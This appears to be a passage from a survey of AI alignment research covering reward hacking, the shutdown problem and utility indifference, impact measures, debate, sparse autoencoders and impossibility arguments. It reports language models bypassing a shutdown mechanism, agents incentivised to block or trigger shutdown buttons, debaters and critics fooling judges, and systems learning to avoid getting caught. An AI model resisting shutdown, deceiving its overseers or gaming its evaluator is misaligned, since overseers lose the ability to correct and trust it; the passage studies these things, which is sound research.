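The general proof is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so we can picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as distance in a fixed direction. Suppose the proxy reward measures how far north a policy is and the true reward measures how far north-east. A step slightly north of west then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Whenever the two directions differ, a conflicting step like this is possible from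 any point surrounded on all sides by other available policies.

If all random policies are available, they fill a region of the map, so such steps are always possible. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and a constant reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such steps remain possible even among only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, because each group still fills a smaller region.

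A finite set of policies is more like a few towns on the map, with no places in between. If we start with the direction of the true reward and turn it slowly, the order of the towns stays the same until two of them tie. The new direction treats those two as equal but reverses no pair, so it is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This fails if all the towns lie on one straight line, because they then all tie at once. Skalse and colleagues overlook this exception in their statement of the theorem.

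The policies without randomness in a finite environment form a finite set, but finite sets may leave little freedom. An environment with two states and two actions has four such policies. Skalse and colleagues found that a reward function can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these four. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be made equal in value without making all four equal.

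Hackability is a worst-case property, so a proxy can be hackable even when the resulting loss is tiny. Suppose the owner values all rooms equally, but the cleaning proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. Cleaning the attic 95% of the time then scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning the kitchen. This makes the proxy hackable, though the owner loses only a twentieth of a room on average, and cleaning everything still gets the highest score on both the proxy and the true reward. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though training on the proxy is very unlikely to find them.

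Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. They cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Yet they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than their theorem, which does not measure how likely or how large a loss is. Their practical advice is easier to defend: developers can limit how hard they optimise, check the resulting policy before using it, or rely on methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitating people.

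### Why an agent might guard its off switch

If a system pursues the wrong goal, people may want to turn it off. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals well. His question is a narrower version of a problem that a 2015 paper called corrigibility.

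Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or make it more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six assumptions behind the first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, like Arrow's social ranking.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the outcome it likes more.
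- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Suppose the agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Interfering raises the chance of its preferred outcome from 50% to 90%, and by the last assumption it has no objection to the interference itself, so it interferes. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it makes a press more likely. Thornley's other two theorems show that agents under similar conditions will often influence whether the button is pressed even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

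The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between the button being pressed and not being pressed. Designers could try to make it value the two outcomes exactly equally, but a small change in one value would upset the balance. If both are worth 10 and one rises to 10.01, the agent has a reason to interfere again.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent's preferences are *complete*. Given any two outcomes, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who cannot choose between jobs in two cities may still be unable to choose after one employer adds £100 a year. If they had been indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer that job.

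Thornley's agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, that is, those in which shutdown comes at the same time. With some further conditions, it then ignores how likely each shutdown time is and considers only how well it does for each one. Suppose it faces these options:

| Option | Value if shut down at noon | Value if shut down in the evening | Chance of shutdown at noon |
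|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | 10% |

Blocking the button takes the agent one unit of effort. An ordinary agent blocks it anyway, because blocking averages 8.2 and leaving it alone averages 6. Thornley's agent ignores the last column and leaves the button alone, because doing so is one unit better whether shutdown comes at noon or in the evening.

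Eckersley wanted unranked outcomes to reflect real doubt about what is good, whereas Thornley uses them so that the agent has no reason to give anything up to keep running longer, even if its designers know exactly what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both uncertainty and incomplete preferences. It studies a game in which an assistant trying to satisfy a person's preferences can block or cause its own shutdown. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one goal to take priority over any amount of another.

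Thorstad points to a different premise. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street but still drop it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. Some proposals of this kind reject Thornley's last assumption and make the agent care about the interference itself. Such an agent could have complete preferences, but its designers would have to specify what counts as interference, and the agent would have an incentive to look for anything they left out.

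Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Thornley's proposal might reduce performance because an agent that ignores how long it is likely to run may have no reason to keep itself in working order.

### Tests in small worlds and on language models

Thornley and four colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines. Each agent moves around a small grid, collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid repeatedly, and its reward for the coins shrinks each time it repeats a run length it has already chosen. The agents learned the best strategy, which is to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible within each length. But because their reward depends on variety, choosing run lengths at random doesn't show that they would refuse to give something up to delay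 shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, where the proposal matters most.

Experiments have tested whether language models resist shutdown, but not whether Thornley's remedy works. In one study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and continued 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

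Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and had received unclear instructions. Thornley's theorem assumes an agent with settled preferences about what happens after shutdown. It is doubtful that a model has such preferences if a clearer instruction can change what it does.

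The maths test is also only one task, and nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any agent trajectory into a shutdown test, so researchers could check a much wider range of situations.

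## Alignment approaches that were tried and given up

Researchers tried to make an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown, but proved that their best version failed. Thornley later proposed leaving some outcomes unranked. Other alignment approaches have lost support without a proof, either after a disappointing experiment or because researchers came to doubt that success would help.

### Paying an agent for being switched off

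In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. A capable system would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made this a formal problem. The programmers have a possibly flawed utility function U_N for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

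1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to cause one,
4. builds other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

Utility indifference adds a compensation to the shutdown payoff. If the agent's first action is a, the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

so the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent does shut down. If the press is the only thing left to chance, the agent also won't accept any cost, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

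They also proved that it fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software to control building machinery, and making the machinery obey the button takes a little extra effort.

| Machinery | Normal work | Shutdown payoff | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 11 | −1,000 | 1,011 | 11 |

The second option is disastrous if someone presses the button, but the compensation cancels the disaster, so the agent chooses it.

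The third condition fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation rises to 10. The agent then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

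The proofs cover one formula in a model with three time steps. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They thought the machinery problem was harder, because any agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will skip the extra work of keeping its machinery responsive to the button. The fourth and fifth conditions therefore conflict unless someone decides how much normal work the agent should give up to do this.

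*Absolutist AI* (2023) says that research on corrigibility has reached "something of an impasse" and proposes giving agents a duty not to interfere with the shutdown button. But work on the original problem has continued. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a successor design, with a proof that it meets the five conditions under stated assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) lists assumptions under which utility indifference itself works. One is that the agent can still obey a shutdown command whatever it did earlier, which assumes away the machinery problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to meet every condition except the fourth, which it addresses in an extension.

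Thornley's version of the problem leaves out the fourth condition. Thorstad's also leaves out the third, because an agent may be right to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Penalties for changing the world

A robot told to fetch a box may knock over a vase on the way if nobody mentioned the vase. An impact measure is a penalty for such side effects, which designers subtract from the agent's reward. Alexander Turner and his colleagues developed a version that compares each action a with doing nothing (∅):

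reward(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here, s is the current situation, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Smashing the vase changes how well the agent could pursue any goal that involves the vase, while seizing resources changes its prospects for almost every goal. The auxiliary goals don't have to be things people value. In 2020, Turner's group reported that a penalty based on one randomly generated goal reduced side effects in a simulated world while the agent still did its task.

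Many researchers doubted that this would matter. In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner, but wrote that he expected little progress on the core alignment problems from impact measures, and that other researchers he had consulted agreed. Turner then publicly asked for reasons to be pessimistic and spent five minutes listing his own:

- The measure might miss harmful actions if the agent can't predict consequences about as well as a person.
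- An agent with a strong penalty might do little useful work.
- The penalty adds computing and training costs, so competing developers would be tempted to weaken or drop it, and one careless developer could be enough for a catastrophe.
- A full solution might not help with teaching an AI system what people value.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had also objected to the low-impact approach. He expected people to lose control gradually, as AI made the world change too fast for them to follow. They would want AI systems to help negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and it is unclear what "low impact" would mean for such a system. He acknowledged that the approach would make sense if people had decided against a rapid transformation and feared causing one by accident.

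Turner deliberately rebutted none of these points. He agreed with some, thought the rest reasonable, and wanted to hear the case against his work before arguing with it. His list is therefore one-sided, and nobody proved or measured any of its claims. The 2020 experiment is evidence against the worry about useful work, at least in a simple world, but not against the worries about competition or gradual loss of control. Turner moved on to theorems about when agents seek power, a question that grew out of impact measures, and later to steering language models by altering their internal activations. No single method replaced impact measures.

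### Arguments with a hidden flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each debater can point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only has to check a small part of it. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems also covered by the theorem on interactive proofs.

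*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers let opponents question a teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

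A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. Each can then be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks a claim at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater may know that F is false, but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

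Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They observed this in only one subject, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, it led them to give up hope that debate could verify any answer supported by steps a person can follow, however many there are. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

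Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the debaters' tasks:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues on that subclaim.
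4. At the last step, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's errors if she got their direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, and in that case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so obfuscation helps her very little.

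Bob can also cast doubt on honest arguments this way, so an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion goes with the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true, but Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments.

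The guarantee's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion when q is 10. At each level of the debate, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward also shrinks by a factor of ρ, and the precision Bob needs to match it multiplies his computation by ρ². Writing out the whole argument multiplies the computation by q per level, so debate saves work in the long run only if q is greater than ρ². In the drug example, that takes at least 17 subclaims per step, which makes the factor of 2³ᵠ over 10¹⁵. A better proof might lower this bound. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, and three new co-authors found and corrected the error.

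The first attempt to train language models with this debate protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter model debate reading-comprehension questions, and found that the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing. They argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the strategies training can find, not just the models' size. That is hard to establish with models this small. In the runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability.

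Researchers have given up the original hope for debate but still study simpler forms of it, which have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind trained one model to solve maths problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a third model as judge. When the solver trained against the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between that method's peak accuracy and the peak from training on the true answers. But the critic tried to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws, and in preliminary runs accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of its criticism. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beats hearing from a single adviser only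 when the judge is capable enough.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could recognise.

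Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported that they had tested whether SAEs could compete with simpler tools at the practical task of detecting prompts with harmful intent. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples.

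The team used Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which included unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in that text. The team expected SAEs to do best here, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

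A linear probe detected harmful prompts more reliably on new data than detectors built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. On the new prompts, the linear probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also lost four to five points on the new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

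Smith and colleagues acknowledged that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse than the linear probe. They had also used SAEs to clean the data. One SAE feature responded to question marks, which led them to notice that all the questions in the training data were harmless. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe too.

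DeepMind's team said that this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had found similar ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple methods on many datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare them with. Their study and DeepMind's share two authors, so the two are not fully independent. DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research and turned to other topics, including comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to them.

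*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. In *Position*, also from 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The question-mark feature is an example of such a discovery, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs. The low recovery rate is a problem for discovery too, because a tool that finds few of the true features will miss most of the unknown ones, though it may still find something useful that nobody thought to look for.

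### Looking for the counterexample first

Developing and testing SAEs took years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, tried to find failures much earlier. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another looks for a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous system. The first then changes the strategy to rule out that story, and they repeat. The story doesn't have to be likely, so a counterexample supports only a claim about the worst case.

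ARC's December 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge* uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be there when it isn't.

1. *Strategy.* Train the system to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer.
2. *Counterexample.* The system learns to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. This is right in every training case and wrong when someone has fooled the camera.
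3. *New strategy.* Let people use AI assistants to work out the answers to harder training cases.
4. *New counterexample.* The system still knows about some kinds of tampering that the assisted people cannot detect, and learns to predict what *they* would say.

ARC found no strategy that survived and later worked on ways to formalise informal explanations of a model's behaviour. The method takes few resources, since a strategy can fail on paper before anyone trains a model. But it can eliminate strategies that would work in practice, because even a rare failure is enough to rule one out.

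In 2022 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi defended a more tolerant attitude toward flawed ideas. He argued that people solve hard problems by producing many odd and inadequate ideas, which they correct, adapt and mostly discard, keeping a small part of each. He called such ideas *productive mistakes*. One critic objected that this assumes a solution exists, whereas mathematicians have sometimes learned that a problem had none. The critic said some researchers should try to prove alignment impossible. Shimi replied that he was open to such arguments.

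Shimi's defence fits some of these cases well. Barnes and Christiano described their problem precisely enough for others to design a protocol to address it, and later designs used the five conditions of 2015 as a checklist. But any failure can easily be called productive in hindsight. A fair test, close to Lakatos's, is whether a later success depended on the failure. The problem Barnes and Christiano described passes only in part, because the protocol that followed, prover-estimator debate, has so far succeeded only as a theorem.

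### What the failures ruled out

The first of the four questions about maturing fields is how precisely a result states what it rules out, and the 2015 paper does best on it. The paper rules out one specific formula, and its argument about machinery extends to every agent that acts as a pure U_N maximiser until someone presses the button. Obfuscated arguments rule out a larger but less clearly defined set of methods, because they threaten any method that splits a hard question into parts and trusts the parts. The SAE experiments count against current designs on tasks where labelled examples are available. The case against impact measures rules out no method, although it may have persuaded people to work on something else.

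Even together, these results ruled out only a small part of the solution space. They were more useful for showing what a replacement must do, such as keep subsystems obedient, cope with flaws nobody can locate, or outperform a linear probe.

It is unclear how often researchers drop an approach without recording why, because the well-known failures are only the ones somebody wrote up. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes how few negative results about SAEs had appeared by early 2025, when the method was already popular. Iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the model, may have faded without anyone recording why. The researchers who reported the obfuscated arguments problem planned a post on why it also affects amplification. A reader later couldn't find the post and asked whether the problem was the main reason that interest in amplification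 seemed to have declined. The question appears to have gone unanswered, so a newcomer can't easily tell whether amplification has a known flaw or went out of fashion.

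## How much weight a formal impossibility claim about alignment deserves

When researchers give up one alignment approach, another may still work, but some theorems seem to rule out every approach at once. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed 44 limits from mathematics, economics, physics and AI research that they considered important for AI, and sorted them into five types by what makes the goal impossible.

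| Type | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No single procedure or set of axioms settles every case | Rice's theorem |
| Induction | Many theories fit the same limited data | No-free-lunch theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce identical data, however much anyone collects | Wants and mistakes that explain the same behaviour |
| Trade-offs | Several desirable conditions conflict | Arrow's theorem |
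| Intractability | An answer exists but takes too long to compute | Tracing the effects of every possible action |

No-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Among all possible strings with a given beginning, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every prediction rule is right for half of them. A rule can do better only if some strings are more likely than others.

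Brcic and Yampolskiy also recorded whether anyone had proved each claim. They marked 31 as proved, some only under strict assumptions, and five as proved without full rigour. The other eight were unproved, at least in part. The five less rigorous proofs include all three of the survey's new results and Yampolskiy's earlier proof that people cannot control AI. In that proof, a system that follows every order literally receives an order to disobey. It can't obey this order without disobeying it, so perfect control is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same argument would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. The argument also doesn't cover other kinds of control, such as having a system interpret orders with common sense.

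Some other claims depend on strict definitions. One is that AI systems cannot explain certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The argument treats an explanation as a formal proof, so limits like Gödel's apply. But a doctor who asks why a system recommended a drug seldom wants a formal proof.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results are the most damaging for AI safety, because those results rule out 100% guarantees. They add that AI systems operate in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. They think people can still obtain probabilistic guarantees, which leaves open how high the probability needs to be.

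### Five checks

Earlier impossibility results, and the ways people misread them, suggest five checks for a new one:

1. *Is the proof valid?* The conclusion has to follow from the premises, and no premise should be the conclusion in other words.
2. *Do the premises describe real systems?* The theorems in *Perceptrons* were correct but didn't cover deep networks, and von Neumann had no evidence that his rule about averages held for the groups he applied it to.
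3. *Does anybody need the excluded goal?* Alfonseca and colleagues proved that nobody can block every harmful action while allowing every harmless one, but people may be content to block some harmless actions too.
4. *Does the goal fail in the worst case or typically?* In Pérez-Acle's simulations, random programs rarely defeated a gatekeeper, but programs written for the purpose did.
5. *What does the nearest achievable goal cost?* Guo similarly wants every impossibility result to come with a "quantified violation cost".

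A claim that fails the first check proves nothing. Its conclusion may still be true, however, so the other checks are worth making.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can completely capture what counts as harm. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a fraction p of outcomes is harmful, the entropy of harm is

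H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The *entropy* of harm measures the uncertainty about whether an outcome is harmful. It is 1 bit when half the outcomes are harmful and 0 when none are. The *mutual information* between harm and a specification is how much the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is that if harm is "external" to the specification, the mutual information is less than the entropy, so some uncertainty remains.

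The first step of the proof is that harm is external, so it contains information that the specification lacks. The second is that a specification that completely captured harm would fully determine what is harmful, which contradicts the first step.

The theorem depends on what "external" means. If it means only that harm is defined somewhere outside the specification, the first step is false. The outcome of a coin toss is external to the notebook in which someone records it, yet the record captures all of its information. If "external" means that the specification always lacks some of the information, the theorem is true but assumes its conclusion. Young suggests testing the claim by measurement, but the proposed inequality allows the two quantities to be equal. That version holds for any two quantities, so no measurement could contradict it.

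The theorem therefore fails the first check, but Young has a better argument for the conclusion. The meaning of "harm" depends on context and changes over time. Chemotherapy may be harmful for a dying patient and beneficial for one who can recover, and a robot's designers may not think to include psychological harm. A fixed list of harms is likely to miss cases like these. This claim is plausible, but it is about people and language, so it needs evidence rather than a theorem.

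The premises also fit real systems poorly. Young assumes that every state of the world is either harmful or harmless, and acknowledges that this leaves out degrees of harm and competing values. In one example, a medical system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. If people disagree about which choice does less harm, there may be no single correct answer for a specification to capture. Young proposes measuring the entropy of harm by how much people disagree, but these are different quantities. People could agree about every case, and the entropy would still be 0.47 bits if 10% of the cases were harmful.

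People probably don't need a complete specification, either. Doctors work without a complete definition of harm. Young replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every field, and may not share human values. Those are good reasons to want a better specification for AI than doctors have, but they don't show that it has to be complete. Young also recommends building systems that can operate safely despite gaps in their specifications, which assumes that people can manage without the complete specification the theorem rules out.

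### What 0.07 bits can cost

Even if the theorem were sound, it would show only that the gap is greater than zero, not how large it is or whether the specification fails often or rarely. For example, if 10% of outcomes are harmful and a specification captures 0.40 of the 0.47 bits, the gap is 0.07 bits.

Young doesn't convert such gaps into error rates, but Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit on them. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of an event that happens as often as the errors do must be at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. With about 0.07 bits of uncertainty remaining, the specification must misjudge at least about 0.8% of outcomes, because an event that happens 0.8% of the time has an entropy of about 0.07 bits. In Young's own example of medical triage, the entropy is 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, which leaves 0.4 bits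 and implies an error rate of at least 8%. The theorem applies equally to both cases, though the minimum error rate is ten times higher in the second.

The kind of error matters as well. Here are two specifications that each capture 0.40 bits, applied to a million outcomes of which 100,000 are harmful:

| Specification | Harmful outcomes allowed | Harmless outcomes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 8,400 | 0 |
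| Cautious | 0 | 16,700 |

The cautious specification makes twice as many errors as the other but allows no harm, and it refuses fewer than 2% of the harmless outcomes. Young proposes judging systems by the ratio of mutual information to entropy and scrutinizing those with low ratios more closely. Both specifications have a ratio of 0.85, so a regulator who used this measure couldn't tell them apart. The theorem doesn't rule out the cautious specification, although writing it may be very hard in practice.

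Whether an error rate of 0.8% is acceptable depends on what the errors do. A forum could probably tolerate a filter that wrongly blocks eight posts in a thousand. The permissive specification would be unacceptable for a system that controls medical equipment, because it allows about one in twelve of the harmful outcomes. These rates are also averages over a particular mix of outcomes, and they could be far higher if hostile users look for cases the specification gets wrong.

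The size of the gap in bits is an even worse guide to safety when harm is rare. Suppose one outcome in a million is a catastrophe. The entropy is then only about 0.00002 bits, so a specification that permits everything leaves a tiny gap and is right 99.9999% of the time, even though it allows every catastrophe.

### Is anything less than certainty enough?

Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. Even a small risk of extinction matters, because it adds up over time. If a system has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. People also can't learn from extinction the way engineers learn from a plane crash.

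But the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2%, however long the system ran. A guarantee of less than 100% could then leave a good chance of survival. Some people would refuse even a 2% risk of extinction, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem about verification can settle.

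In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy concludes that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail, and holds that anyone who says the problem is solvable has to prove it. That demand is reasonable for a company that wants to build a superintelligence. But he also claims that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively disprove his findings. Critics can show that an impossibility argument fails without proving the opposite conclusion, as Hermann did with von Neumann's.

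Yampolskiy wants researchers to keep working on AI safety, and calls for more effort and funding, because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". He also suggests considering limited moratoriums, and replacing a single powerful system with a collection of narrow ones that people can control more easily. These positions are consistent, since someone who believes that nobody can fully control a superintelligence may oppose building one but still want it to be as safe as possible if others build it.

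Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist, has written that he would accept a powerful AI system that does some crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He worries that people have limited time and must succeed on the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, since a failure would kill everyone. Refuting every impossibility theorem about alignment would not affect this argument.

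Yudkowsky also argued against relying on such theorems, in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. (Arbital was a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment.) A method that can't work in every possible world may still work in ours, which is much more orderly than most. For example, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is, roughly speaking, NP-hard, but living things rely on proteins that fold reliably, even if some never reach that shape. Some impossibility results do apply to the real world, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion.

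Arbital suggests testing any theorem that seems to show machines cannot be intelligent by asking whether it would also show that human brains cannot be. We can test alignment claims the same way. Young's argument would apply equally to a hospital's rules for its staff, and Yampolskiy's order to disobey would defeat control over any person who takes orders literally. Yet people often manage to trust and supervise each other. The comparison has limits, because people cope with untrustworthy colleagues partly by virtue of how little damage each one can do, and a superintelligence might have power that no individual has.

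### Many lessons from the same training

The philosopher Lutz argued in the online magazine Persuasion in 2026 that alignment is almost certainly impossible. The argument does not use a theorem about computation. Lutz sees two ways an AI system could acquire moral concern and thinks both will fail.

The first is to work out by reasoning that human lives matter. Lutz follows David Hume, who held that reasoning from facts about the world cannot by itself lead to conclusions about how to act. In people, an innate sympathy fills the gap, but giving an AI system such sympathy is the problem that alignment researchers need to solve.

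The second way is training with rewards and punishments. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many general rules. Developers may punish a system for bad behaviour in tests, hoping it learns "don't do bad things", but it learns "don't get caught" instead. In Lutz's example, a system learns not to pave over Phoenix for a solar farm in a simulation, but does so in the real world.

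The argument about infinitely many rules applies to all learning from examples, including learning to recognise cats in photographs. Infinitely many rules fit any collection of labelled photographs, but trained systems still recognise most new cats because their training favours some rules over others. Lutz correctly infers that training can give no guarantee, but the argument alone doesn't show that training cannot work.

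Lutz's point about getting caught is harder to answer. The rules "behave well" and "behave well when people can punish you" lead to the same actions throughout training, and neither is far-fetched or much more complicated than the other. We therefore can't rely on the orderliness of the world to favour the right one, as we can with photographs of cats. As with the two assistants in Santos-Grueiro's argument, developers would need evidence beyond test results, and it is an open question whether they can get enough. Lutz's argument is a good reason to doubt systems that merely pass their tests, but it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible.

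### Managing a risk that never ends

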